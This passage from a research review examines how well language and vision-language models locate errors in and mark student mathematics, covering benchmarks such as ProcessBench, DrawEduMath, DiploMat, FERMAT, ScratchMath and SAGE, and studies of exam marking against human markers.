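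| o1-mini | Zheng and colleagues | 88.9 | 97.9 | 83.5 | 95.1 |

The reasoning models QwQ and o1-mini did much better than the rest. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of ProcessBench's four sets, o1-mini located 74.8% of errors and GPT-4o located 45.2%. The models had no reference solution, and the prompt asked them to criticise the solution paragraph by paragraph before giving the number of the paragraph with the error. This is a fairer test of a marker than asking for the number alone, and the results make the title *LLMs cannot spot math errors* look too broad even for models of 2024.

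Qwen2.5-Math is again the exception. It located fewer errors than the general model of the same size and family, yet accepted about as much correct work. The gap was wider on olympiad problems, where it located 19.5% of errors and the general model located 38.7%. This fits Lucy and colleagues' account of the effect of training on correct mathematics. Zheng and colleagues also showed that training can reduce this weakness. Training a small Qwen2.5-Math model on PRM800K's human labels of right and wrong steps raised the share of errors it located in GSM8K solutions from 15.5% to 53.1%.

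A model that solves problems well might check a student's work by comparing final answers, but this would miss faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers contained a faulty step in GSM8K, which has school word problems, compared with 18.8% in MATH and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems. A matching answer is therefore good evidence that the steps are right for school word problems, but not for olympiad problems.

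None of the models in Zheng and colleagues' table is newer than 2024. Researchers still use the benchmark, but mostly to test small models trained to score individual steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests a new way to train these models, but a model trained on additional large-scale step labels still has the best overall score in its comparison. That supports Srivatsa and colleagues' view that finding errors needs its own training.

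*Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Graf, 2025) gives a small example of why solving ability might matter. Models labeled each step of solutions to multiplications of two five-digit numbers. GPT-4o had solved 2 of 30 such problems, and o1, a reasoning model, had solved all 30. On 70 steps, o1's labels agreed with a human expert's much better than GPT-4o's did (kappa 0.737 against 0.366). A model that can't multiply the numbers is likely to have trouble checking the product. But the expert reviewed the models' labels instead of labeling the steps independently, which tends to raise agreement, and 70 steps of long multiplication are a narrow basis for a general claim.

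### From locating errors to awarding marks

Marking also requires judging how many marks a mistake should lose. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025 on university physics, first as solvers and then as markers with a mark scheme. For typed work, the models marked GPT-4o's answers to 18 questions, and the researchers compared their marks with a human's.

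Among the older models, one that solved problems well could still mark poorly. OpenAI's o1 earned between 78% and 95% of the marks when it solved problems in the three subjects, but it barely distinguished good work from bad when it marked answers. A line fitted to its marks against the human marker's predicts that o1 would give about 88% to an answer the human gave zero. GPT-4o solved fewer problems than o1, but its marks correlated more strongly with the human's (0.71 against 0.46).

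The newer models solved nearly all the problems and marked far better than the older ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks differed from the human's by 7.6 percentage points on average, and ChatGPT-5.1's by 9.2. On the fitted lines, a worthless answer got about 31% from ChatGPT-5.1 and about 2% from DeepSeek-V3.2, so models that solve problems equally well can differ a good deal in leniency. The improvement may also be partly because the newer models marked each answer separately, while the older ones marked three answers to a question at once, which let the first influence the rest.

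Donaldson and colleagues then directly compared how well models solve problems with how well they mark handwritten scripts to which the researchers had added typical student mistakes. Models that solved problems better made smaller marking errors, with a correlation of −0.68 for text-based problems and −0.50 for problems with diagrams. The researchers conclude that reasoning limits marking more than reading does, since the models marked flawless scripts almost perfectly. But the comparison included at most five models, so correlations of this size can easily arise by chance. The result on flawless scripts is also weak evidence, because a model that assumes the work is right will give them full marks even if it reads them badly.

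The study's other evidence of a link has a similar weakness. On one electromagnetism question, GPT-4o marked faulty answers 89 percentage points higher than the human did, and Donaldson and colleagues suggest that models are most lenient where their own reasoning is weakest. But a gap that large is possible only when the human mark is very low. Because GPT-4o had written all the answers, the questions with very low marks were bound to be ones it could not solve.

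Even when a marker sees a mistake, the number of marks deducted for it can depend on convention. One script used 0.16 metres for a distance given as 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and awarded 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker awarded 1, reasoning that the wrong value spoiled the later results. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human marker might have agreed with Gemini.

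### Work by real students

Unlike VtG and PRM800K, MathEDU, the source of the train problem, contains solutions written by real students. Hsu and colleagues asked six university students to solve 750 word problems each on paper, then had the working typed up. After they removed faulty questions, 4,048 solutions remained, of which 998 were wrong. Three experts in mathematics education marked the wrong equations and wrote feedback.

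The gap between judging a solution and locating its error is as wide here as in the model-written data. The reasoning model o1-mini reached an F-score of 94.7% at deciding whether a solution was correct, but chose the same wrong equation as the experts only 42.0% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 88.2% and 32.1%. The F-scores probably overstate how well the models judge solutions. They seem to treat correct solutions as the class to find, because GPT-3.5, which marked many correct solutions wrong for skipping steps, scored only 33.8%. If so, a marker that passed every solution would score about 85%, since roughly three quarters of them are correct.

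o1-mini did poorly partly because it reported errors where there were none. When students had calculated correctly but stopped before the end, the experts usually marked no equation as wrong, but the model marked one anyway. Telling students that a correct line is wrong may do more harm than missing an error, because they may abandon a method that works.

When Hsu and colleagues also gave three models the reference solution, all three located fewer errors. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, fell from 28.4% to 11.7%. Hsu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the reference solutions differed in format from the students' work. This explanation agrees with the finding on VtG that models struggle when two solutions don't line up.

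Students' writing style also made a difference. Hsu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the task. Given the reference solution, it located between 56% and 61% of the errors of the three students who wrote concisely, but only 22% to 30% for the three who wrote at more length. The most successful student, who used more than seven equations per problem, was the hardest to diagnose. A longer solution has more places where the error could be, so some of this gap would appear with any marker. Six students are too few to separate the effect of writing style from other differences between students.

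GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave o1-mini's feedback an average of 4.70 out of 5. The three experts gave it 1.82 out of 3 and found it long and often off the point. GPT-3.5 tended to solve the problem again for the student, with little comment on the student's own reasoning.

### Checking before replying

Daheim and colleagues proposed a remedy for this in 2024. They observed that human tutors work out what went wrong before choosing what to say, while an LLM tutor usually does both in a single reply. They had one model examine the student's solution and describe the error, then gave that description to another model, which wrote the reply.

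The first stage was unreliable by itself. Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 0.58 at recognising wrong solutions without a reference solution and 0.87 with one. Locating the first wrong step was harder, with scores of 0.56 without the reference and 0.70 with it. The method still improved the replies. Teachers judged replies in 40 conversations without knowing who had written them. When GPT-3.5 answered directly, 30.0% of its replies addressed the root of the mistake and 37.5% were factually correct. These figures rose to 57.5% and 62.5% when it first received a description of the error.

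When the reply model received only an error category, such as "careless" or "misinterpret", its replies were correct less often than with no diagnosis at all. The diagnosis had to include which step was wrong and what was wrong with it.

The experiment was small, and the teachers who rated the replies agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.25. They judged that only 35.0% of replies by human teachers addressed the root of the mistake and only 45.0% were correct. The human teachers may have asked a question where the models pointed directly at the error, in which case the criterion favors blunt replies.

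The benefit depended on whether the description was correct. Llama 3 70B's replies addressed the root of the mistake 82% of the time when the description was correct and 42% when it was wrong. However, slightly fewer of the replies that followed correct descriptions (21% against 25%) gave the student something to do without giving away the answer. Daheim and colleagues think the model was more likely to tell the student the solution when it had a correct description.

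## Why models misread wrong answers in handwritten work

An American pupil drew a number line and placed 18/6 level with 2. Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025), in *DrawEduMath*, asked four models released in 2024 which whole number 18/6 corresponded to on that line, and all four answered 3. That is the correct value of 18/6, but the question was about the drawing. A teacher who relied on the answer would not learn that the pupil had misplaced the fraction.

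The models may have failed to make out the marks, or they may have made them out and still answered with what a correct number line would show. Better photographs would help with the first problem but do little for the second. There is evidence for both. Defaulting to the correct number line explains some of the misreadings that occur even with a clean image, though probably a minority.

### What teachers asked about the pictures

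The DrawEduMath images come from ASSISTments, an online platform where US teachers assign work and students photograph their paper or draw on the screen. Baral and colleagues sampled responses to 188 problems, from Grade 2 to high school, and kept 2,030 images after discarding those that were too blurry or identified the student. Each image shows the problem on the left and one student's response on the right.

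Teachers described each student's response in enough detail for a colleague to redraw it without seeing it. For each problem, they then wrote questions they would want answered about any student's work and answered them for each student, which produced 11,661 question-and-answer pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into another 44,362 pairs with shorter answers. About four-fifths of all the questions are only about what is on the page, such as how many tick marks lie between 2 and 3. A model can answer these without judging whether the student is right, so the benchmark can separate reading from judging better than an exam-marking test can.

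The scores are approximate. When two reviewers each checked 50 of the model-written question-answer pairs, they accepted 47 and 43 of the answers, so even a perfect reader would score below 100% on those pairs. An LLM judge compares each model's answer with the teacher's, and the first judge was generous. Out of 500 answers, it passed 46 that people rejected and rejected 6 that people accepted. By its count, the best of the four 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 66% of the teachers' questions correctly. The four models did worst on questions about correctness and errors, averaging 48%, compared with 77% on questions about things like the type of paper.

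### Five tests of the gap

Lucy and colleagues ran the benchmark on eleven models released in 2025, with a new panel of three LLM judges. They sorted the students' responses into right and wrong using the teachers' answers to the question "What errors does the student make in their response?" All eleven models did worse on the wrong responses, and most of the gap came from questions about what was on the page. The researchers then tested possible reasons for the gap.

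Hard problems attract more wrong answers, and they may also have more crowded diagrams. Lucy and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, so that it compares right and wrong responses to the same problem:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the response is correct, 0 if not) + problem effect + error

β₁ is the advantage that correct work enjoys. It ranged from 5.9 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10.1 for Llama 4 Scout, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain the gap.

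Models might misread wrong answers more often because students who make mistakes also submit messier pages. To check this, the lead author chose one right and one wrong response to each of 168 problems and redrew all 336 with a digital pen, keeping the students' layout. Scores generally rose, so smudges and blur lower accuracy, but all four models in this test still scored lower on the wrong responses.

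| Model | Gap within the same problem (points) | Gap on the 336 original images | Gap after redrawing | Misreadings that match correct students' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

Claude's gap shrank by more than two-fifths, so untidiness may explain a good part of it. The sample is too small to tell whether Claude differs from the other models. Redrawing also removes only some kinds of mess. It leaves half-finished diagrams and oddly arranged boxes, which confused students may produce more often.

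The last column of the table comes from a third test, which examined how models described the wrong responses they misread. One student drew 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, but the model reported 9, the number drawn by students who solved the problem. Lucy and colleagues took questions that teachers had answered for several students and checked whether each wrong description from a model matched the majority of the teachers' descriptions of correct work. Between 29% and 35% of the wrong descriptions matched.

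The other two tests concern the questions about correctness. Lucy and colleagues gave the models the teachers' descriptions along with the images, after dropping 262 images whose descriptions might reveal whether the work was correct. The models then did better on these questions, but still worse than they did on other kinds of question without descriptions. Descriptions that the models wrote themselves helped almost as much as the teachers'. If the models' only difficulty were reading the images, the teachers' accurate descriptions should have removed it. But questions about errors may be harder for anyone, because "What errors does the student make?" calls for a full explanation, while "How many triangles?" calls for a number. The study gives no scores for teachers answering the same questions, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the models.

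About half of the correctness questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the student put the decimal point in the right place. Some models scored close to 50% on these, about what guessing would get. Models also differed in whether they reported errors that were not there or overlooked real ones, and successive models from the same developer did not always make the same kind of mistake.

### How far the expectation of correct work explains the gap

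Lucy and colleagues suggest that models assume by default that a solution is correct, and attribute this to training on mostly correct mathematics. Their main evidence is the matching test, but it leaves about two-thirds of the misreadings unexplained and has no baseline for how often a misreading would match the correct answer by chance. Suppose a student cuts a strip into four parts where the problem calls for three. A model that simply miscounts will often report three, because few other answers are plausible, and the test would count this as evidence for the default. A stronger test would check whether misreadings match the correct answer more often than they match other answers equally close to what the student drew.

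The problem is printed beside every student's work, so a model could solve it and describe the expected drawing without looking at the student's. It would then be right about most correct students and wrong about the rest. Part of the gap may therefore come from models describing correct drawings without reading them, rather than from any special difficulty with wrong ones. Running the models with the student's half of the image covered would show how much, but the five tests do not include this.

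The wording of the questions matters too. Teachers wanted the same questions answered for every student, so some questions assume things a student did not do. One asks how many dots the student included in the array, but the student drew no array. Lucy and colleagues noticed that in such cases models were especially likely to give the answer that would fit a student who had solved the problem correctly. Language models often accept false premises on other subjects too, so some of these errors may have little to do with mathematics.

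The proposed cause, training on mostly correct mathematics, is more doubtful than the default itself, because models make the same kind of mistake outside mathematics. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count features in altered versions of familiar images, such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. Average accuracy was 17%. Removing the background raised it by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had reminded the models of the usual answer. The printed problem on a page of schoolwork could have the same effect. *CounterCount* (2026) also tests models on images that conflict with the usual number of ears or wheels. Training on mostly correct mathematics cannot explain errors about logos, so adding students' mistakes to the training data, as Lucy and colleagues suggest, might not be enough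 to fix the problem. No experiment has yet used DrawEduMath to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on such mistakes.

The yes-or-no results also fit this explanation poorly. A model that expected correct work everywhere should tend to approve it, but several tended to reject it. Perhaps a question about errors prompts a model to look for them, while a neutral question about the drawing does not.

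### Current models and the altered digit

Lucy and colleagues' comparison ends with models released in 2025, so it is unknown whether the gap has closed in 2026 models. During 2025, the gap within the same problem narrowed only slightly for two of the three developers with several models in the comparison. It went from 9.2 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 8.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 9.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 8.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's gap narrowed more, from 8.7 for GPT-4.1 to 5.9 for GPT-5.

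The closest evidence on current models comes from single equations. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the true product is 333) from the recorded pen strokes of real writers, so they knew exactly which digits each image showed. They asked models to transcribe each equation and counted "repairs", transcriptions that turn the false equation into the true one.

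A model that misreads digits will sometimes repair a wrong answer by accident, for example by reading a 5 as a 3. To estimate how many accidental repairs to expect from each model, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama showed it the same handwriting with a triangle in place of the plus, minus or times sign, so that no answer could be right or wrong. They then recorded how often it confused each digit with each other digit. The DrawEduMath matching test has no such baseline for coincidence.

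Ten openly available models made 431 repairs in total, when about 42 were expected. The researchers had set a criterion beforehand that the 95% interval for the ratio of actual to expected repairs must lie entirely above 2, and nine of the ten models met it. They ran the same test on three commercial models, with 900 readings of false equations per model.

| Model | Repairs made | Repairs expected from misreading | Ratio (95% interval) |
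|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7 to 15.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1 to 28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8 to 7.5) |

GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few digits for the test to show whether it favours the correct answer. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 after seeing the other results, so its figure is less reliable than GPT-6 Luna's.

Repairs are rare in the strongest models, at about 1% of readings for Opus 5.5 and Sol. But both models copied false equations less accurately than true ones. Opus 5.5 copied 94.3% of true equations exactly and 83.4% of false ones, while Sol copied 94.1% and 86.1%. Repairs account for only about one percentage point of each drop. The rest must come from other misreadings or from replies in an unexpected format, which also count as inexact. Similarly, on DrawEduMath, models did worse on wrong work but usually did not replace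 it with the correct version.

In another DiploMat experiment, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama kept the handwritten digit the same and changed only the question. Models that reported the digit as written when asked for it alone sometimes changed it to the one that made the equation true when asked to transcribe the whole equation. All ten open models showed this effect. They could therefore read the digit, but the surrounding arithmetic overrode the reading. Models given the same false equations as typed text corrected them at most 0.7% of the time, so they do not simply correct every sum they are asked to copy. The effect also did not depend on poor handwriting, since it persisted in equations whose digits the model read correctly when the operator and equals sign were missing.

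People use context in a similar way and recognise letters more easily inside words than alone. Relying on context helps when a document is correct, because the context matches what is written, but it is harmful when a student has made a mistake. Models' reliance on context has been difficult to remove. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tried several remedies, and none brought more than one model below their criterion without making it less accurate. Some researchers who use models to transcribe student work for marking try to prevent silent correction through instructions. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), for example, tells the model to copy mistakes exactly as written.

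A child's worksheet looks very different from a single equation on a clean background. When the researchers degraded the images to look like scans, only seven of the ten open models met the criterion, one fewer than they had required. On photographs of handwritten solutions, models wrote the correct value in place of the wrong one in 7% to 32% of readings. This suggests the problem is worse on realistic pages, but the figures are only a rough guide because the method for estimating how often models correct an error by accident did not work properly on the photographs.

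### Errors that adults copied out

DrawEduMath mainly tests whether models can tell what is on the page, while other benchmarks test whether they can find the mistake. *Can MLLMs Read Students' Minds?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, ErrorRadar (2024), as testing whether models could locate and classify errors in mostly structured or semi-structured material. Such material made it a poor test of reading a real student's rough work.

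*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) uses handwritten solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The researchers took 609 textbook and exam problems, mainly from Grades 7 to 12, and had GPT-4o put one chosen kind of error into each correct solution. They checked the results, and 43 paid annotators copied them by hand on different kinds of paper and photographed them with phones. The benchmark, FERMAT, has 2,244 of these solutions. In 340 of them the change is harmless, such as a renamed variable, and a good marker should not count it as an error.

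Nine models from 2024 had to determine whether a solution contained an error, locate the error and correct the solution. Four of them had these scores, in percent.

| Model | Detects errors (class-balanced accuracy) | Locates the error from the image | Locates it after transcribing the page | Corrects the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 50 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63 | 43 | 56 | 76 |
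| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Pixtral-124B | 52 | 24 | 40 | 46 |

All four models corrected solutions more often than they located the errors. A model can pass the correction task by solving the problem afresh, because Nath and colleagues accepted any valid method, though they call correction the hardest task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 76% to 50% when it had to detect the error, then locate it, then correct it. It had judged many faulty solutions correct at the first step, so those never reached the correction stage. The model could often solve a problem without noticing that the student's answer was wrong.

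The models also differed in how readily they reported errors, and neither GPT-4o mini nor GPT-4o would make a good marker. GPT-4o mini had the best plain accuracy at detection, 78%, but a marker that flagged everything would have scored about 85%. Its plain and class-balanced accuracy together imply that it caught nearly nine in ten real errors but accepted only about a fifth of the harmless changes. GPT-4o accepted about 85% of the harmless changes but caught fewer than half of the errors.

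To test the effect of handwriting, Nath and colleagues gave models the same solutions as printed images and then as typed text. The models located more errors with each change, but print helped only a little on average, and most of the gain came from typed text. The main difficulty was therefore reading mathematics from an image, and untidy handwriting added less. This agrees with the small effect of redrawing the DrawEduMath pages.

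The gain from typed text could have two causes, however. Typing removes any trouble with the handwriting, but it also removes the pull of the expected answer, since the DiploMat models stopped repairing equations when they received them as text. FERMAT's results cannot separate these effects, but they do show that some of the difficulty lies in judgement. When the prompt named the exact category of error and included an example with an explanation, GPT-4o's class-balanced accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 70.2%.

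Special training can help. *VEHME* (2025) describes a model trained first on experts' reasoning about student solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The model scored higher than the open models on FERMAT and came close to the leading proprietary ones, though it may still struggle with very poor handwriting.

### Children's own rough work

Song and colleagues collected real student mistakes for their benchmark, ScratchMath. It contains 1,720 pieces of rough working by Chinese primary and middle-school students, all with wrong final answers. The model receives the problem, a reference solution, the student's answer and an image of the working, and has to explain the cause of the error and assign it to one of seven categories. GPT-4o drafted the labels and five mathematics teachers revised them. The teachers seem to have revised them heavily, because GPT-4o's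 explanations later matched fewer than half of the final ones.

| | Explains the cause, primary | Explains the cause, middle school | Classifies the error, primary | Classifies the error, middle school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3 | 86.2 | 78.4 | 81.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 65.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 22.0 |

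Song and colleagues examined 100 failures by o4-mini, the best of the sixteen models at explaining the causes of errors, on that task. They attributed 36 to misread handwriting, 17 to a wrong account of the student's reasoning, 16 to invented content and 15 to misunderstandings about format. In the other 16, the judge or the reference answer was wrong, not the model. Excluding those, misreading accounts for 43% of the failures, far below the 87% that Levine and colleagues attributed to faulty transcription in their marking system. The two shares are not directly comparable because a system that marks against a list of criteria has less to infer about the student's thinking, so a larger share of its failures will be failures to read.

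One misreading shows how hard the sorting is. A student solving 4x − 3(20 − x) = 6x − 7(9 − x) correctly reached −6x = −3, then wrote x = −1/2 instead of 1/2. The model read the line as −6x = 3 and blamed an earlier addition. Because x = −1/2 does follow from −6x = 3, the student's last step looked correct and the mistake seemed to be one line earlier.

Song and colleagues class this as a visual failure, and the model may simply have missed a minus sign. But it also had the student's final answer, which would lead a reader to expect −6x = 3. If that answer influenced the model's reading, some of the 36 failures belong with the DiploMat repairs, where models changed a reading to fit its context. Either way, the student would have practised adding negative numbers when her difficulty was dividing them.

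Younger children's writing may add to the problem. Models classified errors better in the higher grades, and Song and colleagues found that older students set out their steps more clearly. However, the models' explanations of errors were slightly worse in the higher grades, so neatness cannot be the only influence.

### Why injected and real errors give different results

Scores on these benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the models had different tasks and different help.

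| Benchmark | Who wrote the page | Where the errors come from | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawEduMath | US students | The students | Describe the work and answer questions about errors |
| FERMAT | Paid adult copyists | GPT-4o, checked by researchers | Decide whether there is an error, locate it and correct it |
| ScratchMath | Chinese students | The students | Explain and classify an error it knows to exist |
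| DiploMat | Images assembled from recorded pen strokes | One digit changed by the researchers | Copy the equation |

Even with the same task, injected errors would probably give different results from real ones. In 80 of the FERMAT solutions, the steps after the altered one still follow from the correct version, so a marker can spot the contradiction without understanding why a student would make the mistake. A real error often carries through the rest of the work. The student who drew 12 squares of red paint, for example, may have reasoned consistently from 12, which would leave no contradiction on the page.

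Injected errors may be harder to catch in another way. When a single digit is altered in an otherwise correct solution, the surrounding work still points to the right answer, and models tend to overlook mistakes in those conditions. In the DiploMat tests, models repaired the altered digit about 19 times as often as expected when it was one away from the correct digit, and about 12 times as often when it was three away. When a student has misunderstood the whole problem, less of the work points to the right answer, though the printed question may still lead the model to it.

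FERMAT's handwriting also differs from students' own. The copyists varied their pens, paper and lighting, but they were copying a finished text, so they had no false starts to cross out or calculations to squeeze into a corner. FERMAT also includes 429 errors of presentation that not every teacher would penalise, such as switching between two terms for the same thing or giving steps out of order. A model that doesn't flag one of these may have read it correctly but not counted it as a mistake.

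Song and colleagues removed illegible pages from ScratchMath, along with mistakes whose cause teachers could not determine, which cut about 3,400 annotated questions to 1,720. The models' scores therefore come from the clearer half of the material, and models will probably do worse when a teacher photographs a whole class's rough work.

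## How accurately models mark handwritten exams

University examiners usually mark mathematics against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, so that every student loses the same number of points for the same mistake. Some rubrics award points for each correct step, while others start from full marks and subtract points for mistakes. The marker only has to decide which criteria apply to the student's work, not why the student went wrong. The best models now agree with human markers on most criteria. Their errors still change some students' results, and the instructions given to the model strongly affect whether those errors raise or lower marks.

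### The SAGE benchmark

Vals AI's SAGE benchmark tests these decisions one at a time. Models receive scans of handwritten undergraduate work and a rubric of possible deductions, and they report which deductions apply. In a published example, a student deriving a series of polynomials correctly reaches ¼(6x² − 2) but simplifies it to (3/4)x² − ½ instead of (3/2)x² − ½. The rubric has seven entries, from losing all 12.5 points for a blank page to losing 2 points for an error like this one. Only the 2-point deduction should be applied, and GPT-5 checks the model's decision on each of the seven entries against the answer key.

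The original version of SAGE scored models by the share of submissions on which they got every check right. Many submissions contain no errors, so a marker that never deducted marks scored 42%. The current version, which Vals AI updated on 19 November 2026, uses class-balanced accuracy, so a marker that never deducts marks scores 50%. Computer science makes up half of the overall score, linear algebra 30% and partial differential equations 20%.

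| Model | SAGE score, November 2026 (%) | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.30 | $69.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.49 | $20.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.83 | $3.93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.46 | $18.26 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 89.25 | $1.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.03 | $39.10 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.77 | $55.45 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.16 | $0.85 |

A few missed errors could change the order of the top models. The linear algebra papers contain only 27 real errors, so missing one lowers a model's score in that subject by nearly 2 points and its overall score by more than half a point. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.8 points, so missing two more of these errors would put it behind.

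A score of 91.3% could mean, for example, that a marker catches 86% of real errors and leaves 96.6% of correct items alone, since the score is the average of the two rates. This split is an assumption, not a measurement of Opus 5.5. On SAGE, about 13 of every 100 checks concern real errors, and this marker would catch about 11 of them and miss 2. It would also wrongly deduct marks on about 3 of the 87 correct items, so roughly one in five of its 14 deductions would be unjustified. If its mistakes fell at random, about three in ten pages with seven rubric entries would contain at least one wrong decision.

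### Leniency and the wording of the prompt

Vals AI describes all ten leading models as lenient because they miss errors at a higher rate than they deduct marks for correct work. The marker in the worked example is lenient in this sense, since it misses 14% of errors and wrongly deducts marks on 3.4% of correct items. But it wrongly deducts marks more often than it misses errors, because there are many more correct items than errors.

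The models could be lenient for several reasons. Some excuse errors they have noticed, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did with apparent typos, while others may miss the error, perhaps because they tend to see the correct answer they expect. Models may also be lenient because most deductions don't apply. When 87 of 100 don't apply, an unsure marker will be right more often if it leaves the student's marks alone. A model that tried to minimize wrong decisions would therefore look lenient on SAGE, where a caught error counts about seven times as much as a correctly withheld deduction.

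When Vals AI added a sentence to its prompt against giving students the benefit of the doubt, the scores of five models changed by up to 4.5 points. Sonnet 5.5 gained most, catching 11 percentage points more of the real errors, and overtook GPT-6.1 Sol for first place among the five. Because the score is class-balanced, catching 11 points more of the errors adds 5.5 points to it. If Sonnet's score rose by 4.5, the model must also have wrongly marked down about 2 percentage points more of the correct work. In 100 checks, that means about 1.4 more errors caught and 1.7 more wrongful deductions, so the number of wrong decisions hardly changed.

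Sapkota and Murshed found that a stricter prompt can also move a model's marks away from human marks. On their discrete mathematics exam, the strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and models withheld credit that the human graders had given for partly correct ideas. With the more generous prompt, the average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended and from 18.4 to 13.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stricter prompting had the opposite effect on SAGE because SAGE scores a model against a fixed key of deductions, while these graders rewarded partial understanding. An instructor can't tell which way to adjust a prompt without comparing the model's marks with some of her own.

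Harsh instructions can do much more damage than this. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and settings on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with two people marking each exam. A short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader pushed 14 of 17 open-weights models to an average error of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit caused this, not the severe tone. One of them, "never give partial credit", alone made two of three models stop. Light fine-tuning on about 3,900 marked answers almost removed this sensitivity and made five small models match or outperform a human grader. However, the training answers came from the exams under study, so another course might need its own marked examples.

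### Three studies of real student work

Three studies from 2026 compare models with human markers on work from university courses and an entrance exam.

| Study | Student work | Models | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, March | 3,945 answers from calculus quizzes | GPT-4.1 mini, with o3-mini for some hard questions | Within 1 point on 68% to 86% of answers, depending on the quiz |
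| Levine and colleagues, May | 600 photographed solutions from two courses | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | Same decision on 87% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the question and model |
| Schaus and Ronval, June exam | 1,752 scripts from an engineering entrance exam | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash | Average difference of 4.7% to 7.1% of full marks for Gemini, 6.0% to 12.8% for GLM |

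Yu and colleagues worked with nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. One model call transcribed the handwriting, and another marked the transcription. The models were slightly stricter than the teaching assistants, giving 0.40 points less on average. Agreement within 1 point is a loose standard, because the published questions are worth only 3 to 6 points each. Some disagreement is unavoidable. When two people marked the same 171 difficult answers with the same rubric, they gave identical scores on only about 45% of them.

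More than twenty reviewers also checked the model's evaluations of 3,851 answers. They rated 80% fully correct, 10% acceptable and 11% incorrect, and more than 90% of the model's scores were within a point of theirs. Because the reviewers were judging the model's output, its marks may have influenced their own. Some of the reviewers were also high-school students. Of the 301 graded students who answered a survey, only about 60% found the feedback mostly or very accurate, and just over half preferred a teaching assistant's marking.

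Levine and colleagues used newer models and had each one transcribe and mark a page in a single call. Their data came from an extra-credit group exercise in a numerical methods course and from supervised midterms in a dynamics course at the University of Illinois. Gemini 3 Flash did best, matching the instructors on 95% of rubric items overall. Its lowest agreement was 89%, on a midterm question with five rubric items. If its errors fell at random, 44% of students would have at least one item marked wrongly on that question. The true share is probably lower, since a bad photograph tends to spoil several items at once. Levine and colleagues consider this accuracy good enough for practice problems but not for high-stakes exams. Their percentages are not comparable with SAGE's because they don't balance the score between items that applied and items that did not.

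The largest test, by Schaus and Ronval, uses only scripts from a high-stakes exam that engineering candidates sat in Belgium in June 2026. Teams of four to seven examiners marked each of the exam's four papers.

| Paper | Scripts | Gemini: average error (% of full marks) | GLM: average error (% of full marks) | Gemini: same pass/fail result as examiners | GLM: same pass/fail result as examiners |
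|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 435 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Analysis | 437 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 89.0% | 77.1% |
| Algebra | 438 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Trigonometry | 442 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 85.3% | 81.9% |

Gemini's marks correlated closely with the examiners' (0.92 to 0.97), and its average mark differed from theirs by at most 3.4% of the scale. But many individual marks still differed. In trigonometry, Gemini would have reversed the result for about 65 of the 442 candidates at a threshold of half marks. Nearly all the reversals across the four papers were on scripts within 1.5 points of the threshold.

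In analysis, GLM's marks were higher than the examiners' by nearly 10% of full marks. Schaus and Ronval found that in long calculus derivations GLM tended to accept steps that looked like the right formula, while Gemini was more reliable at checking whether one line followed from another.

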